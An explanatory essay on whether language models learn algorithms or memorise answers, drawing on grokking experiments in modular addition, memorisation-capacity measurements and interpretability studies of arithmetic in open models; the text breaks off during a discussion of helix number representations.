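# Do frontier AI models learn algorithms or memorise answers?

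## What separates an algorithm from a stock of remembered answers

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which are set by training. The training program shows the network a piece of text, compares its prediction with the real continuation, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction better. This method, called gradient descent, runs over trillions of words. Frontier models, the most capable systems from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, can add numbers and find software bugs, although nobody wrote rules for either task into the network. Researchers disagree about what training has put into the network.

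One view is that frontier models store a vast amount of human text in compressed form and answer by retrieving and blending pieces of it. Another is that training has given them general procedures that work even on cases nobody has written down. The difference matters most in unfamiliar cases, where a general procedure still works but a remembered answer is useless. People also disagree about what models work out during use, with notes, tools and surrounding software, and whether later training moves any of it into the weights.

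### Four explanations of one correct answer

Suppose a model answers 358 + 247 with 605. Any of these could explain it:

- An instance mapping, which is a stored link from one particular input to its answer. The model met this sum in training and kept it. The sum 358 + 248 would need an entry of its own.
- Lookup-style generalisation, which means answering a new input by retrieving and blending the answers to similar remembered ones. A model that remembers 358 + 246 = 604 and 359 + 247 = 606 could settle on the value between them.
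- A collection of heuristics. A heuristic is a rule that works for part of the inputs and fails outside it, and several together cover more ground than one.
- An algorithm, which is a finite procedure that gives the right answer for every input of a kind, including inputs never seen. Column addition, as schools teach it, is one.

It is easy to underestimate how well a lookup table can generalise. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) describes a table that matches each new situation to the most similar stored one and returns the action stored with it. The rule for measuring similarity determines how far from its stored situations the system can generalise, and more data does not increase that distance. Even so, Chollet points out, the system can "solve" any video game for which someone can generate unlimited play, because eventually every new situation is close to a stored one.

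Blending also makes the terms memorisation and generalisation hard to use. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) deals with this by using three sets of 500 chess positions. The first contains well-known positions that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The second contains positions that arise after ten random moves by each side and are absent from the database, and the third contains positions with pieces scattered at random over the board. The paper treats the second set as a test of "associative recall", the recall of solutions from similar positions, which is another name for lookup-style generalisation. But it defines memorisation as accuracy on positions like those in the training data, and generalisation as accuracy on positions unlike them. These definitions measure accuracy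 and don't identify how a model finds its moves. A chess engine that calculated every move afresh would also score well on the well-known positions, without having memorised them.

A single model can use both algorithms and remembered answers. *Generalization or Memorization* (Zhang, 2025) describes training as leaving both mechanisms in the same weights, with the input determining which one produces the answer.

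### The size of an addition table

To add any two whole numbers from 0 to 999 purely from memory, a model would need a table of 1,000 × 1,000, or one million, answers. The largest sum is 1,998, so each answer fits in 11 bits. The table therefore takes about 11 million bits, or 1.4 megabytes, which is a trivial amount for a modern model.

A table of the sums of every two eight-digit numbers has 10⁸ × 10⁸ = 10¹⁶ entries of about 28 bits each, or 2.8 × 10¹⁷ bits (35 million gigabytes). Storing each pair only once, since a + b equals b + a, halves the figure, but that is still thousands of times more than the 1.6 × 10¹³ bits in a network of a trillion 16-bit weights.

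A short program for column addition needs a table that gives the sum of any two digits and a possible carry. This table has 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 entries of 5 bits each, or 1,000 bits in total. The program also needs an instruction to move one column to the left and repeat. It contains a lookup table, but it is an algorithm because it reuses that small table for every column. *Deep learning as program synthesis* (Furman, 2026) builds its working definition of a program on this point, describing a program as a composition of simple pieces that each handle only a few inputs. A single piece that took in the whole problem at once would be a lookup table.

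A model that reliably adds eight-digit numbers, then, has no full table, but it doesn't necessarily have the algorithm. It could use a shortcut that carries into a column only when the two digits immediately to the right add up to 10 or more, ignoring any carry from further right. For 358 + 247, this shortcut gives 505 instead of 605, because the tens digits add up to 9 and it ignores the carry from the units that brings the total to 10. The shortcut takes up no more room than the correct rule. It is right for 91% of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 999 and for about 71% of pairs of eight-digit numbers, if leading zeros are allowed.

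Heuristics can also be combined to give exact answers. If an estimate of a sum is never off by more than 4, adding a rule for the last digit is enough to determine the sum exactly, although neither part adds in the ordinary sense. The combination works as long as the estimate stays that accurate. The size of a full table of answers is a strong reason to doubt that a model uses one, but not a reason to doubt that it combines heuristics in this way.

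### Why a finite test cannot decide

Furman notes that infinitely many programs agree with any finite set of observations. The same is true of test results. A model that gets 1,000 random sums right might follow a rule that fails on one sum in 10,000, because such a rule would pass that test about nine times in ten. Longer tests lower the plausible failure rate but don't bring it to zero. Even when every input can be tested, as with the million pairs of numbers up to 999, a perfect score doesn't show whether the model uses an algorithm or a table of remembered answers.

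The choice of test problems can matter more than their number. Fifty random pairs of numbers up to 999 would expose the carry shortcut more than 99% of the time, but even a million pairs would never expose it if no column added up to 9.

A single error doesn't prove that the rule is wrong, because no physical device gives the right answer for every input. A laptop running a flawless addition program fails once the numbers are too large for its memory. The pattern of errors is more informative. Errors scattered at random suggest a sound procedure carried out unreliably, while errors concentrated in sums where a carry moves across two columns suggest a different procedure.

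### Weights, context and harness

So far the procedure has been somewhere "inside" the model, but it can reside in three places.

A model's procedure for adding two numbers can be in its weights, where a circuit, a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation, takes in the numbers and produces the sum directly. The procedure can also be in the context, the text a model can read while it answers, including its own earlier notes and reasoning. In that case the model writes out the columns one at a time. The weights only have to compute a single-digit sum at each step, and the chain of thought (the written intermediate steps before the answer) records the carry. Or the procedure can be in the harness, the software around a model that supplies tools, memory and control flow. The model writes a request to a calculator, and the harness runs the calculator and pastes the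 result into the context. All three can produce the same answer, so we can conclude little from a correct sum of two eight-digit numbers until we know what the model had available.

People sometimes claim that a model "adapts its own structure", and the claim means something different for each place.

For the weights, learning a new algorithm would mean changing until a new circuit forms. A deployed model's weights normally stay the same during use, as does its architecture, the fixed arrangement of layers and connections. Furman compares the architecture to a generic grid of logic components and the learned weights to the configuration that turns the grid into a particular circuit. Zhang describes how the pattern of activations, the temporary values that pass through the network, changes from word to word. Test-time training is an exception because it updates a model's weights on the task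 at hand while someone is using it.

A model adapts in context when it writes down a rule, a plan or a correction and later steps follow it. The same weights then carry out a different computation. This can be a real change of procedure, but it lasts only as long as the text stays in the context.

For the harness, learning an algorithm means that the model saves a script or a file of notes, or rewrites the control flow where the software permits it. These changes can persist into later sessions even though the weights stay the same. It also matters who wrote the procedure. Chollet observes that when an engineer studies a test problem and codes the solution, the only intelligence at work is the engineer's. The same caution applies to a harness that comes with its method built in.

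### Two meanings of distillation

The word distillation often blurs the question of where a procedure sits, because people use it for two processes.

Distillation, in the looser sense, means compressing many examples into a rule. Furman describes a small network that first stores thousands of sums and then, with further training, replaces them with a compact method that reproduces them all. The network learns this method from examples through gradient descent, without a second model.

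Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of a teacher, which can be another model or the same model given extra help. Training adjusts the student's weights until its outputs match the teacher's, which often include the probability the teacher gave to each possible next word. In harness distillation, a special case, a model learns to behave without a specialised harness the way it did with one. Training a model to do immediately what it previously had to work out each time is called amortisation.

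Distilling an ability into a model and learning an algorithm can each happen without the other. Suppose a teacher model with a perfect addition algorithm labels all one million sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a large student model is trained on them. The student could store each answer separately and match the teacher on every sum without learning any rule. So when a developer reports having distilled an ability into a model's weights, we know that the weights now produce the behaviour, but not whether they do so with a table, a set of heuristics or an algorithm.

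### Chollet on skill and the acquisition of skill

Sceptics usually start from Chollet's 2019 paper, which criticises measuring intelligence by performance. Chollet argues that a developer can reach any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data, without improving the system's ability to handle anything else. He therefore defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, how much experience it had, and how far the new situations differ from the old.

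Chollet's formal version separates an "intelligent system" from the "skill programs" it produces. During training, the system receives situations one at a time, produces a skill program to respond to each, gets a score and feedback, and updates itself. Only the last skill program goes on to the evaluation. In Chollet's example, the intelligent system is the procedure that builds and trains a neural network to play a game. The finished network is only a skill program, a fixed record of what the system had learned by the end of training.

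On Chollet's account, a language model with fixed weights looks like a skill program. The fit is imperfect because the model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its context, though Chollet does allow skill programs a working memory and some adaptation within their task. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) avoids part of this problem by treating the efficiency of acquisition as a flow and deployed intelligence as a stock. The flow is the useful structure a system gains per unit of work it expends, so a system that has stopped learning has zero flow but keeps its stock.

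Chollet's measure also doesn't test whether a model has an algorithm. By his definitions, a sorting program that has been proved correct shows no generalisation, because nothing about its future inputs is uncertain. A model could contain a flawless procedure for addition and get no credit for it. Whether a model computes or remembers is a separate question from how efficiently it learns, and the debate regularly confuses the two.

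Other writers have doubted the definition itself. The 2024 dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* treats efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but expresses doubt that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that applying the definition through one family of puzzles may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles.

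Chollet created the puzzles, which are known as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids and asks the test-taker to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the test, has softened the sceptical case. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which Chollet co-wrote, says that base models answering without reasoning steps are still limited to memorisation and "interpolative retrieval". It says reasoning models can adapt to some extent, but only where they have knowledge of the field and a way to check answers. The paper also describes how a developer could now improve a model's skill at ARC by having a model generate puzzles, solve them and verify the solutions, then training on the reasoning, millions of times over. As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used ARC's number code for colours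 in its reasoning although the prompt didn't include it. This is good evidence that the training data contained ARC material, but it doesn't show how the model solved the puzzle.

### The case that compression yields procedures

The opposing argument begins with the link between prediction and compression. Anyone who can predict a text well can store it in little space by recording only the places where the prediction fails. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, built on this in a 2023 talk that *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"* transcribes. He argued that a good enough compressor, given two files together, will use patterns in one to shorten the other, and that the space saved measures the structure they share. The ideal compressor would find the shortest program that outputs the data. The length of that program is the data's Kolmogorov complexity, which no computer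 can calculate in general. But Sutskever describes neural networks as small computers, and gradient descent as a search through the programs they can run.

The researcher Dan Selsam described training on human text as an attempt to find the shortest program that explains everything people have written. He said this in OpenAI's 2025 conversation about GPT-4.5, which is quoted in the notes in *GPT 4.5*.

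Given a million addition problems, a compressor that finds column addition can replace 11 million bits of answers with little more than the 1,000-bit digit table. The carry shortcut would leave 90,000 wrong answers to correct, so compression here favours the true algorithm over the heuristic. But the answers to a dozen problems take only 132 bits, which is less than any rule would take. Whether compression favours a procedure therefore depends on how often the training text uses it. The argument also assumes that gradient descent comes fairly close to ideal compression.

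Furman defends that assumption as a hypothesis and supports it with a version of the table calculation. A standard class of methods needs at least on the order of ε^(−d/r) parameters to approximate an arbitrary smooth function of d inputs within an error ε, where r measures smoothness. For an image of a million pixels, that is far too many to be practical. Networks do classify images, so the functions they learn must have some special structure. Furman proposes that it is the structure of programs, in which simple steps are composed and reused, and that the world is compressible in the same way as software. He concedes that no proof shows the structure has to be compositional, and that the clean examples of algorithms inside networks could be exceptions. He replies that other algorithms may be there in a form researchers cannot yet read, which is reasonable but makes the hypothesis hard to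 refute.

The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Chollet called language models a "big interpolative memory" on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024, yet in a blog post quoted in Sawtell-Rickson's *LLMs as a Repository of Vector Programs* (2024), he described what they store as millions of small programs, which a prompt fetches and runs on the input. He also made an exception for models inside a search loop, a kind of harness, in remarks reproduced in *François Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*. Sutskever said in November 2025, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Both sides could accept that a model has an exact addition algorithm in its weights. They would still disagree about a task whose program appears nowhere in the training text, and about how many examples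 the model would need to learn that program.

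## How a small network moves from memorising to computing

The claim that compression leads to procedures is hard to test on frontier models, because their training text is too large to search for every remembered answer and nobody can interpret all of their weights. A small network that learns a single table of sums avoids both problems. Researchers know every example it saw in training, can test it on every example it didn't see, and have worked out in detail how one such network gets its answers.

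The usual task is addition modulo a prime number p, which works like a clock with p hours. Modulo 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6 and then start again, so 5 + 4 = 2. The experimenter trains the network on some of the p × p possible pairs of numbers and tests it on the rest. Each number reaches the network as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4.

### Training accuracy first, test accuracy much later

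*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) trained small transformers, which share the basic design of today's large language models, on tables of this kind. Its best-known run used division modulo 97, with half of the equations for training. The network got almost all of these right within 1,000 training steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed near chance for about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only after nearly a million. This sudden rise in accuracy on unseen examples, long after the network has fitted the training examples, is called grokking. A test at step 10,000 would have found only memorisation, although accuracy on the training equations was already as high as it would get.

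The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. When the networks were trained on around 25 to 30% of the entries in a table of permutations, removing another 1% lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. With much more data, the two accuracy curves rose almost together.

On some tables, the networks did not generalise within the allotted steps. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorised the examples, even when trained on 95% of the entries. That table also comes from a short formula, so gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find a short rule even when one exists.

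### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied addition modulo 113. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, and it grokked after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set). They then worked out the trained network's method from its weights.

The method treats each number as an angle. For a frequency w = 2πk/p, where k is a whole number, the network converts the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). These are the coordinates of two points on a circle. With k = 1, the p numbers sit in order around the circle. With k = 2, each step from one number to the next covers twice the angle. The network then multiplies coordinates together to get those of the sum:

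cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

This amounts to rotating by a and then by b. Wrapping past p needs no separate step, because p steps always make a whole number of full turns. Finally, every candidate answer c gets a score:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b modulo p. The network adds the scores from several frequencies and outputs the candidate with the highest total.

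Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4. With k = 1, each step is worth 51.4 degrees, so 5 and 4 together make 462.9 degrees. That is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, which is the position of 2. The scores are:

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
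| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answers score 0.62. With both frequencies, these scores become 2 and 0.40. The gap widens because the two circles arrange the numbers differently, so a candidate close to the right answer on one circle is further away on the other.

The extra frequencies matter more when p is 113. With any single frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998, so a little noise could reverse their order. The main network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

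The network does store each number's place on the circles. But that is 113 sets of coordinates, reused across all the sums, rather than 12,769 separate answers.

### Evidence from removing parts of the network

Researchers could mistakenly see a neat pattern like this in weights that work some other way. To rule that out, Nanda and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the network (ablation) and measured the effect on its loss, the prediction error that training reduces.

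Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not. Deleting everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. Replacing 433 of the network's 512 neurons with simple formulas, each using the sines and cosines of one frequency, raised the loss by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged.

The last step of the computation reads the neurons along ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss, though this was a small change because the loss was already tiny. Removing only those ten raised it from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing. Together, the tests are about as strong as evidence of this kind gets that the network depends on the proposed computation and needs little else.

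The same method shows when the circuit formed. Nanda and colleagues tested saved copies of the network from earlier in training, measuring how well each copy did with only the five frequencies and how much worse it did on the training data without them. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised answers without using the five frequencies. From then until about epoch 9,400, training and test loss hardly changed, but the circuit grew steadily and took over more of the training answers. The test loss dropped suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the memorised part shrank.

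The jump in accuracy therefore came well after the circuit had begun to work, and a tester who looked only at answers would have missed about 8,000 epochs of progress. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated measurements of such progress most completely. It also points out that researchers usually derive the measurements from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

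### Why training comes to favour the rule

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, use two opposing pressures to explain why a network keeps changing after it gets every training example right. The loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in its right answers, which it usually does by making its weights larger. Weight decay, a common addition to training, penalises large weights. If two circuits both give the right answers, the one that produces more confidence for the same total size of weights is more efficient, and training gradually shifts weight to it from the other.

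A memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because it has to store something extra for each new example. A circuit that computes the rule already covers new examples, so its efficiency stays the same. There should therefore be a critical amount of data above which the rule-computing circuit is more efficient. Grokking then occurs if the network also learns the memorising circuit faster, so that it relies on memorisation at first and on the rule later.

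Varma and colleagues tested the central assumption by training some networks on random answers, which they could only memorise, and others on enough real sums that they relied almost entirely on the trigonometric circuit. With more data, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, while the computing networks did not.

The theory also predicted a behaviour that the team had not seen reported before. They took networks that had learned the rule perfectly and continued training them on a small part of the same table. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. As the theory had predicted, the strength of the weight decay did not change this threshold. So a network can lose a rule it has learned, even when every example in its later training obeys the rule.

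Near the critical size, the two circuits should be evenly matched. Of 200 runs in that region, at least six ended with clearly partial generalisation, and one of these reached 83% accuracy. This small number is consistent with the theory, which allowed for partial generalisation but did not require it.

The main objection is that grokking can happen without weight decay, as it did in Power and colleagues' million-step curve. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent itself also favours efficient circuits, but less strongly than weight decay does, which would also explain why grokking takes longer without weight decay. However, the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (methods that discourage overfitting). Efficiency is probably a large part of the explanation,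 at least where weight decay is present.

Whether generalisation is delayed also depends on whether a network memorises the training data before it learns the rule. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers of many sizes on modular division. They measured how long each took to generalise, and how long a network of the same size took to memorise an equal amount of random data. Among networks large enough to learn the task, the smaller ones generalised without any delay, even when they had room to memorise the whole training set. Larger networks memorised faster, and consistent grokking began at roughly the size where memorising became faster than generalising, though with a systematic offset.

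A delay also does not prove that a network has found an algorithm. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) controlled the overall size of the weights to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic tables. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found grokking even in linear regression, which fits a straight line or plane to data. The evidence that the addition network learned an algorithm comes from the ablations.

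### The clock and the pizza

Even a fully confirmed circuit describes only the network it came from. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar transformers on addition modulo 59, and both got every sum right. One used the rotation method (the "clock") and the other used a different algorithm (the "pizza").

The two networks differed in their attention, the part of a transformer that sets the proportion each position in the input contributes to the next step. In one, an ordinary transformer, these proportions depended on the input, which let the network multiply one input by another, as the clock requires. Zhong and colleagues fixed the proportions in the other, so its attention could only combine the two inputs in equal parts.

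The pizza starts from the same circle, but takes the point halfway between a and b. The line from the centre through this midpoint is the same for every pair with the same sum, so its direction is enough to determine the answer. Reading off the direction takes only absolute values, which ordinary neurons produce more easily than products. For each candidate c, the score becomes:

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

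The extra factor is the distance from the centre to the midpoint. In the example modulo 7, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 equal 2. With k = 1, the clock gives the right answer a score of 1 and the nearest wrong answers 0.62 for both sums. The pizza gives 0.90 and 0.56 for 5 + 4, but only 0.22 and 0.14 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is close to the centre. Adding a second frequency, k = 2, helps because it puts 6 and 3 close together on the circle, which raises the extra factor to 0.90.

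Zhong and colleagues confirmed the difference in several ways. When they isolated one circle at a time, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the pizza network's scores, and the clock formula for about 75%. Small changes to the representations of a and b had nearly identical effects in the pizza network, as they should if only the average matters, but different effects in the clock network. The pizza network also depended more on having several circles. It got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with its three main circles, while the clock network needed only three to get every sum right.

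These algorithms gave identical final answers, so accuracy tests could not distinguish them. Only the pizza algorithm's confidence falls when a and b lie far apart on its circles, so measuring confidence can tell them apart.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between the two extremes and found a sharp change from pizza to clock. Many of their networks fitted neither description. Of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy on unseen sums, only about a third arranged the numbers in clean circles by the team's strict criterion. With two to four layers, the share was between 6 and 12%. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later analysis. Perfect generalisation on a table this small is strong evidence that the networks do not store separate answers, but nobody has identified how most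 of them compute the sums.

### How much a network can store

The size of a full table of answers counts against memorisation only if networks have a limited capacity to store it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured that capacity by training transformers on random strings. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so any improvement in predicting them must come from storing them. As the training set grew, the amount each network stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. (Parameters are the weights and the other numbers that training sets.)

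Networks of different shapes stored between 2.9 and 4.2 bits of information about the data per parameter, well below the 16 or 32 bits that each parameter occupies in a computer. Doubling the numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits don't store anything about the data.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 11 million bits in the table of three-digit sums would take about 3 million parameters. The table of eight-digit sums would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ parameters, even with each pair stored only once. That is 40,000 times as many as a trillion-parameter model has, and far more than any existing model has.

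The networks in the table of measurements had at most about 7 million parameters, so applying the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter to a model with a trillion is a long extrapolation. Song and Ye used the same general method on their own small transformers, which store one answer per sum instead of a string, and found a lower figure of 0.785 bits per parameter. At that rate, the three-digit table would need about 14 million parameters. The lower figure strengthens the conclusion about eight-digit sums.

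A network can learn a rule even when it has room to memorise the whole table of answers. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed had roughly 227,000 parameters, based on its published dimensions. At 3.6 bits each, they could store about 800,000 bits, and the complete table of sums modulo 113 needs only 87,000. Even at the lower rate that Song and Ye measured, the network could hold the table twice. It still ended up with the rule, so a shortage of space can't explain why. Weight decay penalises large weights whether or not the network is full.

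Limited capacity may matter more for large language models. When Morris and colleagues trained networks on real text, the networks memorised particular passages until their capacity was full. With more text, they memorised less and learned general patterns instead. The researchers also call this change grokking, although it comes from enlarging the dataset rather than training longer on the same one.

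Their paper gives the example of a model with 8 billion parameters and about 7 terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, such a model can store 3.6 gigabytes, about a two-thousandth of the text. Text can't be compressed nearly that much, so the model can't have stored most of it word for word. It could still have stored the passages and facts that occur most often.

### A rule underneath memorised errors

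In the examples so far, a rule replaced the memorised answers. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained simple two-layer networks, without attention, on half of the sums modulo 113, and replaced up to 80% of the training answers with random wrong ones. No rule predicts these errors, so a network can fit them only by memorising them, and a rule cannot replace those memorised answers.

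At 80% noise, only about 1,300 of the 6,400 training answers were correct. Large networks fitted both the right and the wrong answers, and did badly on the test sums. Liu and Lu then kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights. The remaining network had near-perfect test accuracy. The discarded part, run on its own, reproduced most of the memorised errors and did poorly on new sums.

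The rule came from training rather than from the filter, even though Liu and Lu already knew that the solution consists of waves. The filter only removes things, and the remaining waves add correctly only if their starting points line up, with the offset for a plus the offset for b matching the offset for the answer. They did line up, which only training could have arranged. The wrong answers were also scattered over 112 possibilities while the right ones all followed one rule, which helps to explain how a network could learn the rule from a minority of the examples.

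The rule was spread over many neurons that also stored memorised errors. Liu and Lu tried to separate the two by ranking neurons and removing the less useful ones, but this improved test accuracy much less than the filter did. To extract the rule, they had to know what kind of structure to look for, and nobody knows that for most of what a language model does.

Stopping training early wouldn't have isolated the rule either, because the networks fitted the wrong answers slightly faster than the right ones at the start.

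These networks had learned a nearly perfect rule but still gave wrong answers. Poor test scores are therefore weaker evidence against a learned algorithm than they appear to be, at least when the training data contain many errors. Correct answers don't prove that a network has learned an algorithm either, since a memorised table can also produce them.

### From toy tasks to large models

These experiments show that gradient descent can build an exact computation from examples alone, even when memorising was possible. They leave open whether it usually does so in a language model, and there are several reasons to expect differences.

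The small networks saw the same few thousand examples thousands of times, while a large model reads most of its training text only a few times. A large model is therefore unlikely to learn addition through a sudden change long after it has fitted its training data. Varma and colleagues give another reason. Modular addition has one family of circuits that memorises and another that generalises, with nothing in between. Language needs many circuits, for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on, and a model learns them at different speeds. Varma and colleagues expect efficiency to matter for language too, but a sharp jump depends on the gap between the two families.

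The algorithm is also limited to the network's 113 symbols, so it has no way to represent a 114th number. It covers every sum in the table, including those the network never saw, but it does not extend to whole numbers of arbitrary length. A language model receives numbers as digits or groups of digits and has to handle carries, so evidence about its arithmetic has to come from studies of language models.

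Competition between tasks does seem to carry over. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) began with small networks that learned 32 simple tasks at once, some much rarer than others. The narrow networks learned a little of a rare task whenever an example appeared, then lost it as updates for the common tasks overwrote it. The wide networks had room to learn the common tasks thoroughly. After that, those tasks caused only weak updates, and progress on the rare task could accumulate. The narrow networks could represent the rare tasks, but they didn't learn to do so when trained on the mixture.

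Huang and colleagues then tested the idea on language models. They trained open OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text, mixing in new tasks at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex, and in these models the updates for different tasks interfered less with each other. Whether a model learns a task therefore depends on the model's size and the task's frequency as well as on whether a short rule exists. The researchers measured how well the models did the tasks and whether the tasks' features were present inside them, but they didn't reconstruct an algorithm, whereas Nanda and colleagues did so for the sums modulo 113. Even the largest model they trained was small compared with frontier models.

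## What has been found inside large models that do arithmetic and counting

Unlike the small networks in the previous section, which learned a single table of sums, a language model picks up arithmetic while learning to predict text of every kind. It reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or groups of digits. Researchers have examined the internals of several language models to see how they add two short numbers. They ask the model to answer without writing out any steps, so the procedure that produces the answer has to be in the weights.

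Two studies of almost the same open models seem to conflict. One found that the models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics, while the other found that they use trigonometry.

### A collection of partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, which have between 6 and 70 billion parameters. Each prompt was a short problem, such as "226 − 68 =", with one of the four basic operations and numbers that each fit into one token. The team kept only problems the model solved correctly.

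Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching to find the components that mattered for arithmetic. This involves running the model on one problem, replacing one component's activation with its value from another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measuring how much the answer changes. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads (units that each move information between positions in the text) copied the numbers and the operator to the final position. Layers of neurons in the second half of the network then produced the answer there. When the researchers kept this circuit and replaced everything else with its average activation, the circuit retained 96% of the full model's performance, by a measure based on the score of the correct answer.

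About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5%, were enough to solve the problems. The team plotted each neuron's activity against the two numbers in the problem, and many of the plots showed simple patterns. One neuron was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of those results. Others responded to an even first number, or to a number within a certain range. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron might raise the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, a second those from 140 to 165, and a third those ending in 8, so 158 would be the only number raised by all three.

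An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule of this kind. The matches are approximate, because each required only about 60% overlap between the problems that most activated the neuron and the problems the rule covers.

Nikankin and colleagues then disabled all the neurons that followed a particular rule. Accuracy on problems covered by the rule fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, and it generally fell less on other problems. In a more demanding test, they took a single problem, worked out which rules should apply to it, and disabled the neurons that best fitted those rules. This harmed performance far more than disabling the same number of neurons from rules that did not apply. These results are good causal evidence that the rules predict which neurons the model depends on for a given problem, although the neurons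 may also do things that the rules don't describe.

The collection of heuristics built up gradually across saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from its training. In every copy that could do arithmetic well, disabling 25 of the relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. The researchers found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism, unlike in the modular-addition network, where a rule replaced memorised answers.

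They also compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The failed problems had a larger number of relevant neurons on average, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. The errors seem to come from weak support rather than missing rules.

This account leaves 9% of the most important neurons without a label. The researchers also chose the types of rule by looking for patterns that people would recognise. Nor does the account fully explain where the neurons get their inputs. For example, a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 must receive input that already reflects the difference between the two numbers.

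### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe a possible source for those inputs in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

All three models represented a number by its position on a straight line and on four circles. The representation of a number a is a weighted combination of nine quantities, which are a itself and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The researchers call this a helix because a line combined with a circle makes one. A number's position on the circle with period 10 repeats every ten numbers, so it gives the last digit.

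Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, as the clock network did for modular addition. For 36 + 59, the angles would be:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum of the angles | What it shows about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

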